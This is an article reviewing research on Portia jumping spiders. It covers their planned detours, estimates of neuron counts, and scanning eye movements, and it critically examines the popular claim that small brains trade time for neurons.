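# Jumping spider planning and whether small brains can trade time for neurons

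## Portia, its brain and the claim about time

*Portia* is a genus of about 20 species of jumping spider from Africa, Asia and Australia. The jumping spider family, Salticidae (salticids), has more than 6,000 species, most of which seem to catch insects in the open, without a web. *Portia* prefers to eat other spiders. It often reaches them by a detour, an indirect route that may first lead away from the prey or out of sight of it, and it may spend a long time looking the scene over before it sets out. Its brain would fit on the head of a pin. Popular writers explain the behaviour by saying that the spider makes up for its shortage of neurons by taking more time, doing in sequence what a larger brain does all at once. Many experiments support the account of the behaviour, but the explanation is mostly conjecture and combines claims that need different evidence.

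### A spider that walked away from its prey

Research on the detours goes back to a chance observation in 1987, which Cross (2024) recounts in *Comparative Cognition*. In a rainforest in Queensland, Australia, the biologists Robert Jackson and Stim Wilcox released a female *Portia fimbriata* on a tree trunk below another spider's web. They expected it to step towards the web, but it turned one way, then another, and wandered off, and they assumed it was lost. They slowly packed up their gear, then looked at the tree again. The spider had gone around and up the trunk and was now on a vine above the web. It attached a line of silk to the vine, lowered itself level with the resident spider, swung in and killed it. It had not touched the web before the attack.

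One sighting like this proves little, because nobody watched the middle of the walk and a spider that wanders up a tree may come across prey by luck. Jackson and Wilcox published more field observations in 1993, and laboratory experiments have since given spiders a choice of routes under conditions that would reveal whether they succeeded by luck. Cross recalls that in 1987 nobody discussed spider cognition except as a joke.

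The approach from above makes sense given how the prey senses its surroundings. Web-building spiders see poorly and rely mainly on the tension and vibration of silk. Jackson and Harland, in *Reading a Spider's Mind*, describe the web as part of its owner's sensory apparatus as well as a snare. A hunter that steps onto the silk therefore risks giving itself away to an animal that can kill it. When a *Portia* touches the leg of a pholcid, a long-legged web spider it commonly hunts, the pholcid often wraps it up and eats it. *Portia* can also pluck the silk to control what the resident does, or take a path that brings it up behind a dangerous spider. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, suggest that the danger may have favoured these flexible methods, because the hunter has to fit its tactics to the particular spider in front of it.

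An animal that hunts other predators has good reason to be slow, whatever the size of its brain. A long pause before a detour might reflect a small brain taking a long time to compute, or it might reflect caution, and the length of the pause alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### How many neurons

Cross and colleagues point out that nobody has counted the neurons in a salticid's brain, but popular accounts put the number at 600,000. The science writer Margaret Wertheim (2007), in *Web Media*, described this figure as roughly half the count for a fly or a honeybee and named no source. The science-fiction novelist Peter Watts (2009) also gave the figure without a source in *Iterating Towards Bethlehem*, a blog post that did much to spread the claim about time. Watts got the story from a 2006 *New Scientist* article by John McCrone, and the number may have come from there too.

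Anatomists have produced counts for other spiders. According to *A three-dimensional immunofluorescence atlas of the brain of the hackled-orb weaver spider*, most work on the spider nervous system concerns one species, *Cupiennius salei*, a large wandering spider that hunts without a web. The standard figures for it come from a 1984 anatomical study by K. S. Babu and Friedrich Barth. In *Miniaturization does not change conserved spider anatomy*, Propistsova, Makarova and colleagues (2023) compared those figures with their own for *Rayforstia*, a Tasmanian spider less than a millimetre long. Outside the spiders, Raji and Potter (2021) counted the cells in the fruit fly's brain in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*.

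| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the whole central nervous system | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rayforstia* | about 19,800 | about 34,700 | Propistsova and colleagues |
| *Cupiennius salei* | 50,890 | about 100,000 | Propistsova and colleagues, from Babu and Barth |
| Fruit fly | about 199,000 | not given | Raji and Potter |
| Jumping spider, popular figure | 600,000 | not given | Wertheim; Watts |
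| Human | 85 billion | not given | Cross and colleagues |

Some of the confusion in the literature comes from the word "brain". A spider's central nervous system is one compact mass around the gullet, and "brain" can mean all of it or only the forward part that handles the eyes, fangs and palps. This is probably why Sivertsen (1989), in *The Physiology of High-Order Visual Neurons in the Jumping Spider*, reports 50,000 to 100,000 neurons for the brain of *Cupiennius*, while Cross and colleagues refer to tens of thousands in "much larger spiders" than salticids, even though both rely on Babu and Barth.

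The figure of 600,000 looks too high compared with these counts. It would give a salticid three times as many neurons as a fruit fly and nearly twelve times as many as the brain of *Cupiennius*, a bigger animal. Wertheim's comparison with a fly also fails, at least for the fruit fly. Imprecise figures can persist even for a famous laboratory animal. The University of Arizona's *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* gives the fruit fly approximately 100,000 neurons, about half of what Raji and Potter counted.

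*Cupiennius* is an imperfect guide, however, and an estimate based on it could be too low for salticids, which devote far more of their brains to vision. Sivertsen cites old anatomical work in which the optic ganglia, the clusters of nerve tissue that serve the eyes, made up 25% of brain mass in salticids, against 7–12% in wolf spiders and 3–4% in spiders that sit in webs. Some of the neurons in this visual tissue are very small. In *Phidippus*, another salticid genus, Hill (2022), in *Neurobiology and vision of jumping spiders*, lists nuclei of 4–5 micrometres for neurons that serve the side-facing eyes and about 15 micrometres for the giant cells under the leg ganglia. A salticid brain could therefore hold more neurons than its size suggests, though nobody knows how many more. A figure in the tens of thousands, or perhaps somewhat over a hundred thousand, fits the anatomy better than 600,000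 does, but it is still a guess based on related spiders.

Brain size is an unreliable guide to the number of neurons. *Rayforstia* has more than a third as many neurons as *Cupiennius* in a body smaller than a pinhead, partly because its cells are smaller. Its cell bodies average 3.9 micrometres across, against 12–20 in the larger spider. A sea hare, a giant sea slug whose brain is much bigger than a whole fruit fly, has only 18,000 neurons. The same problem arises within a species. Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes (2021), in *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains*, put young orb-weaving spiders into tiny cylinders and compared their webs with those that adults had built in cramped spaces. The smallest spiderlings weighed about a tenth of a milligram and the adults about 80 milligrams. The spiderlings made all the adjustments that the adults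 made, in at least seven independent features of the web, and no less precisely. By a rough estimate, they may also have had about as many neurons as the adults. If so, a tiny brain need not be short of neurons, and the spiderlings had no shortage to make up for with extra time.

The uncertainty about *Portia*'s neuron count hardly matters for the comparison with people. A human brain has about 140,000 times as many neurons by the popular figure, and more than a million and a half times as many by the *Cupiennius* figure. A single human neuron may connect to thousands or tens of thousands of others, a number that rivals the total number of neurons in a spider's brain. Cross and colleagues conclude that spider-sized brains have no room for the loops of activity through huge populations of cells that large brains can rely on. If so, a spider may solve its problems in a different way from a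 mammal, rather than running a large-brain procedure slowly as the popular story suggests.

### Where the claim about time came from

Salticid researchers had considered a milder version of this idea for decades. Michael Land, whose papers of the late 1960s revealed the layered retina of the salticid's main eyes, once said casually that watching a salticid scan was almost like watching it think. Hill reports the remark secondhand, from Jackson. Duane Harland, Simon Pollard and Jackson later made the comparison more carefully, in a passage Wertheim quotes. They hypothesized that the spider's brain pieces an image together as muscles swing the eye tubes to and fro behind the fixed lenses. If that proved right, they wrote, recording the eye movements might be almost like seeing the animal think. Their comparison depends on a hypothesis about vision, which does not include the claim that the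 brain reuses its circuits to save on neurons.

McCrone's article in *New Scientist* told the story to general readers and added an account of the spider's nervous system. Watts came across it in January 2009 and made the two comparisons that people still remember. He compared *Portia* to a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that carries out any calculation one small step at a time. He also compared it to the Sinclair ZX80, a home computer whose screen went dark while the user typed because it could not run the keyboard and the display together. According to Watts, *Portia* lacks the circuitry to do everything at once, so it does everything in sequence, "by timesharing", building up the brain it needs a few percent at a time.

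Watts told readers to take the story with a grain of salt because he had found no research paper behind it. A reader then sent him to Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), a study of whether salticids can tell routes that lead to prey from routes that do not. Watts said this made the research "officially credible", and the paper did make the behavioural part credible. But the reader also thought it a pity that nobody seemed to have followed up the neurology, and Watts agreed that the paper was "purely behavioral", with none of the neurological underpinnings mentioned in *New Scientist*. It had also appeared nine years before the magazine article. Neither Watts nor his readers could name a research paper supporting the part of the story about circuits.

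The times in the two popular accounts do not agree either. McCrone gave about a quarter of an hour for the spider's inspection of the scene; Watts gave two hours. That is an eightfold difference between a story and its retelling, in the one quantity on which the whole argument depends. Watts also reads the two hours as processing time, as though the spider needed all of it to take in a single picture. A stopwatch started when a spider begins to look and stopped when it walks off measures something else. The interval may include rest, wariness and repeated looks at the same spot, and it runs together two kinds of scanning, turns of the whole body and movements of the retina inside it. (Watts gets the eyes wrong as well. He credits the spider with "crude compound optics", but a salticid's main eyes each have a single lens and a single retina, as Jackson and Harland explain.)

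### Serial, parallel and three claims in one

Serial processing means doing steps one after another, where later steps may use the results of earlier ones. Parallel processing means doing many steps at the same time on separate hardware. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions. A machine with one adding unit needs seven rounds. A machine with four units can add four pairs in the first round, two pairs of results in the second and the last pair in the third. Using one unit trades time for hardware, but the machine still needs memory to hold the running total. Time-sharing means reusing the same hardware for different parts of a task in turn.

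Every brain, including a spider's, does many things in parallel. Hundreds of receptors in the spider's retina respond to light at once while other neurons keep its legs in position. When a commenter asked Watts whether he meant that the spider had a serial brain, he replied that he meant the algorithms it was running, not the brain itself. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't specify which algorithms are serial, and at least three different things could be happening in sequence.

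The spider could be sampling the scene in sequence. The patch of retina that picks up fine detail covers only a small part of the view, so the spider has to move it about to see the rest. This is the best supported of the possibilities and the least surprising. People have 85 billion neurons, and they also move a small area of sharp vision along the lines when they read. An animal with this kind of eye has to look at things piece by piece, however many neurons it has. Eye-movement recordings can show the order in which a spider inspects a scene, but not whether it looks in sequence because it lacks neurons.

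Time-sharing in the strict sense, which the comparison with the ZX80 implies, means that the same neurons deal with one part of the problem and then the next. Testing this would mean recording from particular cells while a spider works on a detour, to see whether they take on different parts of the job at different moments. Such recordings are very hard to make because spiders move their limbs partly by hydraulic pressure, and their body fluid is under so much pressure that the usual techniques for reaching the brain do not work. *Researchers record sight neurons in jumping spider brain* (2014) describes how one team solved this problem in *Phidippus audax* by inserting a hair-thin tungsten electrode through a hole so small that it sealed itself around the metal. The news release presented this as a first, although Sivertsen had recorded from visual neurons in salticid brains at Caltech in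 the 1980s.

Sivertsen's results are marginally relevant to the question. Some cells responded to a fixed region of space wider than the retina could cover without moving. This suggests that the brain combines retinal input with information about where the eye is pointing, which an animal would need to do to join successive glimpses together. The results don't show whether cells change function during a plan. The animal was also a salticid other than *Portia*, and Hill warns that findings in one salticid species do not necessarily hold for the rest.

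Another possibility is that the spider considers routes one at a time before it moves. Behavioural experiments alone can test this. If the spider does consider routes in sequence, adding routes should tend to lengthen the inspection, and the order in which it looks at them should have some effect on where it goes. A spider could also sample the scene piece by piece without ever comparing routes, perhaps by following a simple rule such as heading for whatever object seems to connect with the prey. Even a spider that compares routes one at a time could use separate neurons for each, rather than sharing circuits between them.

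All three could be true and the popular explanation could still be wrong, because it also claims that the spider takes a long time because it has few neurons. This is plausible, since Quesada-Hidalgo and colleagues note that a smaller set of neurons may be less able to carry out parallel processing and store memories. Supporting the claim for *Portia* would require comparing animals with different numbers of neurons on the same task and finding that those with fewer neurons take longer but do as well in the end. Nobody can set up that comparison yet, because there is no neuron count for any salticid.

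## Choosing a detour before setting out

*Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus* (Hill, 1979) offers an explanation of detours that requires little insight from the spider. A *Phidippus* waits near the top of a plant, and if it sees an insect on another stem, it usually has to take an indirect path along stems and leaves to get there. Hill proposed that the spider divides the trip into stages. It finds a visible part of the plant that might lead to the prey, which Hill called a secondary objective, and heads for it. Then it stops, turns to face the place where the prey should be, and picks its next target. Because a stem offers only two directions of travel, the spider can get through a complicated plant by repeatedly choosing the direction that brings it closer to its current target.

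Hill tested this with upright dowels joined by strips of green paper. The lure was a dead fly on a hair, and the only connection to it ran off to one side. In 159 trials with four spiders, the spider set off towards the connection 150 times, and it turned to face the connection before moving in 145.

To use this method, the spider must also remember where the prey was and correct that memory for its own movement. If a fly is 20 centimetres away and 35 degrees to one side of the spider's path, it will be about 61 degrees to the side after the spider has run 10 centimetres. Hill removed the fly from view as soon as a spider set off along a bar, and found that spiders made larger turns after longer runs, as the geometry requires. One spider turned accurately even when he switched off the light as it began to run. In a test that involved climbing as well as moving sideways, eight spiders corrected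 for both kinds of movement in 158 of 198 trials.

Hill used four spiders that would chase a lure repeatedly, and each ran the dowel problem about 40 times. He alternated mirror-image versions, so a habit of turning one way can't explain the result. But these totals don't show what a spider does the first time it meets such a problem.

### When the route leads away from the prey

Hill's rule of heading for objects closer to the prey works as long as the right path starts roughly toward the prey. In 1994 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson tested *Portia fimbriata* on routes where the spider first had to walk away from the prey to reach the pole that led to it, and the spiders managed it. *Distance assessment of detours by jumping spiders* (Aguilar-Arguello, Gerhard and Nelson, 2020) reports that *Trite planiceps*, a New Zealand salticid, also managed this, but that *Phidippus audax* failed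 a test of this kind in a later experiment by other researchers. Hill's rule may therefore be enough to explain how *Phidippus* chooses a route, but too simple for *Portia*.

The lure stayed in view during the 1994 tests, however, and almost every *Portia* turned towards it again when it reached the top of the first pole. A spider that can keep checking on its prey has less need to choose a route in advance, because it can correct its course on the way.

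### Two bent rods and a hidden lure

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) ruled out that possibility in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*. (Araneophagic means spider-eating.) Each *Portia fimbriata* started in a small pit at the top of a cylinder 25 centimetres high, which stood in the middle of a wooden base a metre square. Two aluminium rods rose vertically from the base, bent into horizontal ramps, then climbed again and ended above a plastic dish each. A dead spider, glued to a cork disc, hung from a human hair over one of the dishes. The *Portia* could see this lure and both rods from the top of the cylinder. After it climbed down, the rim of the dish hid the lure until the *Portia* was climbing the second vertical section of the correct rod. The longest route was about 1.4 metres, and the *Portia* was no more than a centimetre long.

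Before leaving the cylinder, the spider scanned its surroundings by standing more or less in one place, pivoting its body and repeatedly pointing its principal eyes at objects around it. Tarsitano and Jackson discarded any test in which a spider left without scanning. In the remaining tests, they scored the spider's choice by the first pole it touched.

The researchers then compared spiders that faced the same two poles but had the lure in opposite dishes. Spiders that merely prefer the nearer or left-hand pole will choose it wherever the lure is, so a choice that changes with the lure's position must depend on that position in some way.

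The experimenters used three arrangements of the rods and a mirror image of each. They tested each of these six layouts, or sub-procedures, with the lure at either end, which made 12 set-ups. In some set-ups the correct pole stood on the far side of the cylinder from the lure, and in some the spider had to walk past the start of the wrong route to reach the right one. They tested 624 females, all reared in the laboratory and new to detours. In five of the six sub-procedures, spiders chose the pole that led to the lure significantly more often than chance. In the sixth, very few spiders chose any pole when the lure hung over one of the dishes, so there was too little data to draw a conclusion.

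This design rules out several simple explanations. The spiders could not follow visible prey, because none was visible on the way to the pole. They had no training, since each contributed a single result. Scent is also an unlikely explanation. The experimenters soaked each lure in alcohol for an hour, sealed it with adhesive, and wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests so that a spider couldn't follow its predecessor's trail. Any odour that escaped from the lure would have drawn spiders towards it, which was the wrong direction in the set-ups where the route first led away.

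The result describes only the spiders that made a choice, and most did not. Even at the best times of day, fewer than half touched either pole. They did so most often in the early morning and around 4 p.m., roughly when the species is active in the wild. Between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., only five of 64 touched a pole. Tarsitano and Jackson left those hours out of the main analysis, though including them would not have changed which results were significant. The other spiders probably didn't refuse for lack of hunger, because all had gone ten days without food and the results include only those that stalked a live spider afterwards.

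Of the spiders that chose neither pole, 85% wandered around the base and then walked off. The share that chose a pole varied between set-ups, but the accuracy of their choices did not detectably vary. Tarsitano and Jackson inferred that *Portia* attempts a detour only when it can make out the correct route with enough confidence. They checked whether spiders were less likely to choose a pole for certain types of route, such as those that led away from the prey or past the wrong pole, and found no pattern.

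Leaving out undecided spiders cannot by itself create a preference that changes with the lure's position, so the finding about choice holds. The finding shows that *Portia* can choose correctly in advance, but not that it usually does so when it has the chance.

Almost half of the spiders that chose wrongly gave up at the top of the first pole, nearly five times as many as at any other point. Spiders on the correct rod dropped out at a fairly even rate, and 35% abandoned it before reaching the dish. The spiders could not see the lure from the top of either pole, so seeing it cannot explain the difference, and Tarsitano and Jackson did not know what could.

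The spider may remember the direction of the prey, as *Phidippus* does, or the layout of the ramps, and find that the view from the pole doesn't match. Alternatively, the spiders that chose wrongly may have had a weaker memory of the scene from the start and been more likely to quit anyway. That would explain why more of them quit, but not why so many quit at the same place, so it is more likely that they noticed something at the top of the pole.

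### Removing the prey altogether

Other salticids also eat spiders, but they ignored the walkways that *Portia* used, Greshko reported in *Jumping Spiders Can Think Ahead, Plan Detours* (*National Geographic*, 2016). Fiona Cross and Jackson solved this problem by using the spiders' dislike of getting wet. For *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (2016), they stood a tower on a platform surrounded by water. From the top, a spider could see two boxes, both too far away to reach by jumping. One held lures made from small spiders and the other held pieces of leaf. A separate roundabout walkway led from the platform to each box.

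Once the spider had left the top of the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes so that the sight or smell of the prey could no longer guide it. In 1997, the prey had still been hanging behind the rim of its dish. Cross and colleagues report that 251 spiders (94%) chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one. According to Greshko, some spiders on the wrong path paused, which Cross took to mean that they had expected something else.

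Published accounts disagree about whether 14 or 15 species took part. The abstract, which is the better authority, gives 15 and reports that every species chose correctly significantly more often than not. A later review, *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* (2023), also gives 15. Greshko gives 14. Cross and Jackson's 2019 description of the experiment also adds up to 14, with "another five" *Portia* species and nine species from other genera. They had just been discussing *Portia fimbriata*, so the smaller count may leave that species out.

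It is also unclear whether the totals of 251 and 15, which Cross and colleagues give in a passage about *Portia*, include the other genera. If they cover all 15 species, there were about 18 spiders per species, enough for a significant result in each if the errors were spread evenly. If they cover *Portia* alone, the 94% success rate does not apply to its relatives, and the evidence that those succeeded is the statement in the abstract.

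### Deciding whether to detour at all

In the wild, a *Portia* may have both a direct and an indirect path to its prey. A spider that has learned only that a place contains prey might take the indirect path even when the direct one is available. Cross and Jackson (2019), in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, tested this with juvenile *Portia africana* four millimetres long. They again used a tower in a pan of water, but with one display and one roundabout walkway. In some trials they added a causeway straight across the water to the display.

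The display held either nine dead spiders or nine pieces of dry brown leaf, and a wall hid it from any spider that had left the tower. To take the direct path, a spider walked to the front edge of the platform, where the causeway began if there was one. To take the detour, it walked away from the display to the start of the walkway. It could also leave over a low exit wall. The table shows how many spiders went to each place.

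| Display | Causeway | Front edge | Start of walkway | Exit wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves | present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

When prey was on display and there was no causeway, 38 of the 60 spiders that chose a route to the prey started on the detour. When there was a causeway, only 11 of 60 did. The sight of prey alone therefore doesn't explain the detours, and neither does a liking for walkways, since none of the 49 spiders that saw leaves went to one. Scent is again an unlikely guide, because the experimenters had stored the dead spiders used as prey in ethanol and coated them with lacquer, and they cleaned the apparatus and changed the water after every trial.

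The causeway, unlike the prey, may have remained visible from the platform. A spider could therefore have remembered only that there was prey and chosen a route after climbing down. Cross and Jackson tried to limit this by counting only spiders that walked directly to the edge or the walkway, without looking elsewhere for long. This makes a late decision less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the 2016 experiment is better evidence that spiders can choose a route before setting out.

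The 2019 results are also less clear-cut than those of 2016. When there was no causeway, more than a third of the spiders that chose a route went to the front edge, where only water lay ahead. Of the 38 that correctly went to the walkway, only 12 reached the display within 45 minutes without doubling back, compared with 41 of the 49 that chose the causeway. Cross and Jackson write that spiders which had reached the walkway seemed simply to follow it, but most did not complete it by the experiment's criteria. The evidence that the spiders choose where to start is much stronger than the evidence that they go on to complete the route.

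A trial counted only if the spider stood on the tower for at least ten minutes and faced the relevant parts of the scene for at least four minutes in total. Cross and Jackson used corresponding criteria in 2016. A spider that decided in three minutes would not have qualified, so the long inspections in these experiments can't show how long a *Portia* needs to decide.

Jumping spiders may take a detour because of danger as well as distance. Cross and Jackson recount an earlier experiment with *Portia occidentalis* and spitting spiders, which spray a sticky gum over prey and attackers. A female carrying eggs holds them in her jaws and has to let go of them before she can spit. *Portia* usually walked straight up to females with eggs but circled round behind those without. The prey remained visible, so this is weaker evidence of planning, but it shows that the choice of path can depend on how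 dangerous the prey is.

### What "planning" has to mean

Whether these spiders plan depends on what counts as planning. Cross and Jackson say an animal plans when it solves a problem before acting, using a representation, which is an internal state that stands in for something absent and guides behaviour towards it. They borrow a scheme from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a Darwinian creature acts on solutions built in by natural selection, a Skinnerian creature finds its own by trial and error, and a Popperian creature works out what to do before acting. Cross and Jackson place *Portia* in the Popperian group.

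Under this definition, the detour experiments must show that the spider settles on a route before setting out, that its choice depends on where the prey is and how the paths connect, and that it remembers what it needs once the prey is out of sight. The 1997 and 2016 experiments together make a good case for all three. The spiders had no chance to learn by trial and error, and they went to the correct pole when there was no prey left to guide them. The ability may be innate, but natural selection could not have supplied the solution to a particular arrangement of rods.

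The representation could be very small, however. While still on the tower, a spider might trace the path from the prey back to a pole by eye. Whether this is possible depends on what it looks at and in what order. It could then forget the prey and the ramps and remember only which pole to go to, which is a single yes-or-no fact when there are two poles. The spider might even store this as a direction of travel, which Hill's *Phidippus* could keep track of in the dark. Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Tarsitano in which 19 *Portia* went to the side they had faced just before leaving and seven switched. The direction they last faced predicted their choice fairly well, but some spiders must have used other information or changed their minds.

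Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, define planning more strictly, as the brain imagining possible futures, evaluating them and then acting on the result. They point out that the number of futures grows so quickly with the length of the plan that finding the right sequence of actions becomes intractable. A path with ten forks and two branches at each has 1,024 possible routes. *Portia* faced only one choice, between two poles, after which the rod or walkway determined its route. A spider could pass such a test without imagining either journey.

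The detour experiments offer only limited support for the popular claim that *Portia* makes up for having few neurons by taking more time. No experiment has shown that it searches through hundreds of routes one by one, which might well take a brain with few neurons a long time. Choosing between two poles doesn't require such a search.

Some researchers doubt that even the weaker definition applies. Cross and Jackson cite Louise Barrett's proposal that *Portia* makes up for its small brain with simple rules. They also cite the theory of extended cognition, which treats objects outside the body, such as a spider's web, as part of the animal's thinking and so relies less on internal representations to explain behaviour. Japyassú and Laland (2017), in *Extended spider cognition*, say only that spiders "behave as if planning routes in advance", although they accept that experiments have demonstrated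 the ability.

Cross and Jackson reply that the evidence for planning in several settings doesn't fit either view. Their reply is convincing against any account without memory, since the emptied boxes held no cues to where the prey had been. It is less convincing against accounts based on simple rules. Tarsitano and Jackson sorted the spiders' routes into types and found no such rule, but tracing a path back from the prey is itself a fairly simple rule, and a spider that followed it before leaving the tower would still be planning in Cross and Jackson's sense.

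The word "detour" can also mislead when people compare *Portia* with larger animals. Experimenters usually test dogs and cats by putting food behind a see-through barrier. To reach the food, the animal has to stop pushing at the barrier and walk around it, so the test depends largely on self-control. *Portia* had no barrier to push against in these experiments, so Tarsitano and Jackson were reluctant to draw a close parallel with vertebrates, although they thought the spider's detours were about as complex as theirs.

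### Length, risk and shortcuts

Ximena Nelson's group at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand has asked what else spiders consider when they choose a route. Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues gave two salticids that do not specialise in hunting spiders, *Trite planiceps* and *Marpissa marina*, a choice of four routes. Two were short and two were long, and one of each length led to a dead fly. The spiders could see the ends of all four routes from the starting platform but not after leaving it.

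If the spiders had weighed both distance and food, most of them should have taken the short route to a fly. Of 53 *Trite*, 24 took that route, 20 took the short route without prey, and nine took a long route. *Trite* thus preferred short routes but showed no significant preference for those with prey. The 63 *Marpissa* showed no preference for any route, and only 25 completed the one they chose. The authors suggest that remembering an invisible goal among four routes was too demanding.

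*Marpissa* spent longer scanning before it set off but did not choose better. The *Marpissa* spiders that turned towards their chosen goal more often before leaving were more likely to finish, but this could reflect motivation as easily as extra processing.

The same group found a different pattern when spiders were trying to escape. In *Risk assessment and the use of novel shortcuts in spatial detouring tasks*, Aguilar-Argüello, Gerhard and colleagues (2019) put *Portia fimbriata* and *Trite planiceps* in a stressful situation with several ways out that differed in length and risk. *Portia* was more likely to pick the shortest and easiest way, while *Trite* was faster both to decide and to escape. Some spiders found their own shortcuts instead, including a higher proportion of *Portia* than of *Trite*. There was no prey at the end, so the choice cannot have depended on a memory of prey,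 and *Portia*'s ability to assess routes is not confined to hunting.

This comparison is the closest the detour studies come to showing that spiders trade time for better decisions. Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues suspect that *Trite* gives up careful assessment for speed. But the two species also differ in how they hunt and where they live, and the group attributes differences in spatial ability to how complex each species' habitat is. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of a shortage of neurons from those of caution.

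Aguilar-Arguello and colleagues (2020) suggested that *Portia*'s ability to plan without experience might be unique among invertebrates. They thought a few of its close relatives could also make long detours, but that other jumping spiders needed either practice or a moving target in view. Cross and Jackson (2021), in *Odour priming of a mosquito-specialist predator's vision-based detouring decisions*, then reported planned detours in *Evarcha culicivora*, an East African jumping spider that isn't one of those relatives. This spider hunts blood-fed mosquitoes, and it chose paths according to whether they led to its preferred prey. Odour also affected its motivation and attention. Scent can therefore influence whether a jumping spider makes a detour even when it can't reveal the route, which is a good reason to control for scent in experiments.

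Nelson is now testing a hypothesis about why planning might have evolved in such a small animal. University of Canterbury's *$1.35 million grant to study lion-like jumping spiders* (2024) announced three years of funding from the Human Frontier Science Program for work with Johns Hopkins, Northwestern and Hubei universities. According to University of Canterbury's *Planning with a miniature brain*, the hypothesis is that planning is useful when predator and prey can both see a long way and the habitat is partly open and partly cluttered. A hunter can then judge its options from a distance and has something to hide behind as it moves.

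Malcolm MacIver of Northwestern University has developed a similar idea for vertebrates. In *NIH Biographical Sketch Common Form*, he summarises a 2020 modelling study in which planning helped animals survive only in certain environments on land. Most of *Portia*'s usual prey sees poorly, so Nelson's team intends to watch *Portia* hunt other jumping spiders, which also have excellent eyesight, in patchy surroundings.

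If the hypothesis is right, *Portia*'s long inspections may depend as much on what it can see and where it can hide as on the size of its brain. Nelson told the NZ Herald that the first challenge was to design a route that stopped spiders from backtracking after a bad decision, because an animal that can easily undo its mistakes has little need to plan. In her earlier mazes, the spiders had avoided the intended routes by taking shortcuts.

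## Scanning: how the spider inspects a scene piece by piece

Scanning can mean either the whole-body turns a *Portia* makes before leaving a tower or the movements of the retinas inside its head. Michael Land described the retinal movements in 1969, and researchers watched the body turns in the detour experiments. The body turns predict fairly well which route a spider will take, and they suggest that it finds the route by following a simple rule about where to look next.

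### Eight eyes that divide the work

A salticid's large principal eyes face forward and see colour and fine detail. The three secondary pairs see no colour, but together they cover about 350 degrees around the spider. One secondary pair is vestigial in most species, so the other two provide most of this view. The anterior lateral eyes look forward from either side of the principal pair, and the posterior lateral eyes look sideways and back.

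When the secondary eyes detect a moving object, the spider quickly pivots to bring it in front of the principal eyes. The secondary eyes can watch the whole surroundings at once, but the principal eyes have to examine the target bit by bit. In a 2018 article from UMass Amherst, the biologist Elizabeth Jakob compares the principal eyes to a flashlight beam that lights a little of a room at a time. Using an eye tracker that shows the spider a picture and films its retinas in near-infrared light, her team found that the principal eyes need help from a secondary pair to follow a moving object.

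De Agrò, Rößler and Shamble (2024), in *Eye-specific detection and a multi-eye integration model of biological motion perception*, studied how the secondary eyes of the jumping spider *Menemerus semilimbatus* divide up the task of detecting motion. They used a magnet to hold each spider above a floating ball, so that the ball rotated when the spider tried to turn. They painted over some of its eyes and moved a dot across two screens. The anterior lateral eyes covered about 100 degrees in front of the spider, and the posterior lateral eyes covered the other 260.

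The team then showed each spider two clouds of dots at once, one whose dots moved like the joints of a walking animal and one whose dots moved at random. A spider can't tell the clouds apart by following a single dot, because they differ in how the dots move relative to each other. The 58 spiders that could use only their anterior lateral eyes turned more towards the lifelike cloud. The 60 that could use only their posterior lateral eyes and the 61 that could use both pairs showed no preference.

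The result for the posterior lateral eyes is weak. When the team applied the same scoring method to the first experiment, it failed to show that spiders with only these eyes turned towards the dot, which was the only target. That test was small, but the method could also have missed a preference between two targets.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, spiders with all their eyes open had turned more towards the random cloud. De Agrò and colleagues explain the reversal with a hypothetical three-layer circuit. The first layer is the light receptors in the secondary eyes. In the second layer, cells serving the posterior lateral eyes respond to anything that crosses the view, while those serving the anterior lateral eyes respond only if neighbouring dots move together. Each cell in the third layer compares the signal from one part of the view with a slightly delayed signal from the part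 next to it, and fires if one arrives without the other.

When a lifelike cloud drifts from the side to the front, both sets of second-layer cells respond in turn, so the signals match and the third layer stays quiet. A random cloud sets off only the cells for the side view. When it moves to the front, the second layer stops responding, so the third layer fires and the spider turns to look. No part of the circuit holds a picture of the object, even though the spider seems to have expected something.

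The model doesn't fit all the new data. It predicts that spiders with both secondary pairs of eyes open will prefer the random cloud, but the 61 spiders in that condition did not. De Agrò and colleagues suggest that the clouds spent too long at the side of the view, or that the spiders had little reason to turn when paint covered their principal eyes. They also accept that the experiment may have missed a real preference.

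They present this division of labour as a way for a small brain to manage with limited resources. If they are right, the spider saves neurons in nearly the opposite way to the time-sharing in the popular explanation. Each pair of eyes has its own first processing area in the brain, and these areas work in parallel, each doing one narrow job instead of switching between jobs.

The 2014 recordings from *Phidippus audax*, made with the hair-thin electrode, showed that some brain cells combine input from the principal and secondary eyes. The experiments did not test whether a cell's function changes while a spider works out a route. According to Hill's 2022 review, nobody has recorded from several receptors at once while the eye tubes were moving, so how the brain processes a sweep of the retina is largely unknown.

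### A narrow retina on the move

Each principal eye is a long tube with a lens at the front and a retina at the back. The lens can't move, but six muscles swing and twist the rear of the tube. Land traced a single nerve fibre to each muscle, so 12 fibres steer the two eyes. Human eyes also have six muscles each, but many fibres supply each muscle.

Land built an ophthalmoscope, an instrument for looking into eyes, and used it to watch a spider's retina through its own lens while the spider looked at simple shapes. He turned knobs to keep a marker centred on the moving retina, and a plotter recorded the path. Jackson and Harland, in *One small leap for the jumping spider but a giant step* (2009), describe the four kinds of movement he found:

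- Spontaneous movement is an irregular sweep across the scene, and the two eyes may move separately.
- A saccade is a quick jump that brings the centres of both retinas onto a target.
- Tracking keeps them on a target that moves.
- Scanning usually follows a saccade. The retinas sweep from side to side across the target every one or two seconds and also rotate slowly, through about 50 degrees, over 5 to 15 seconds.

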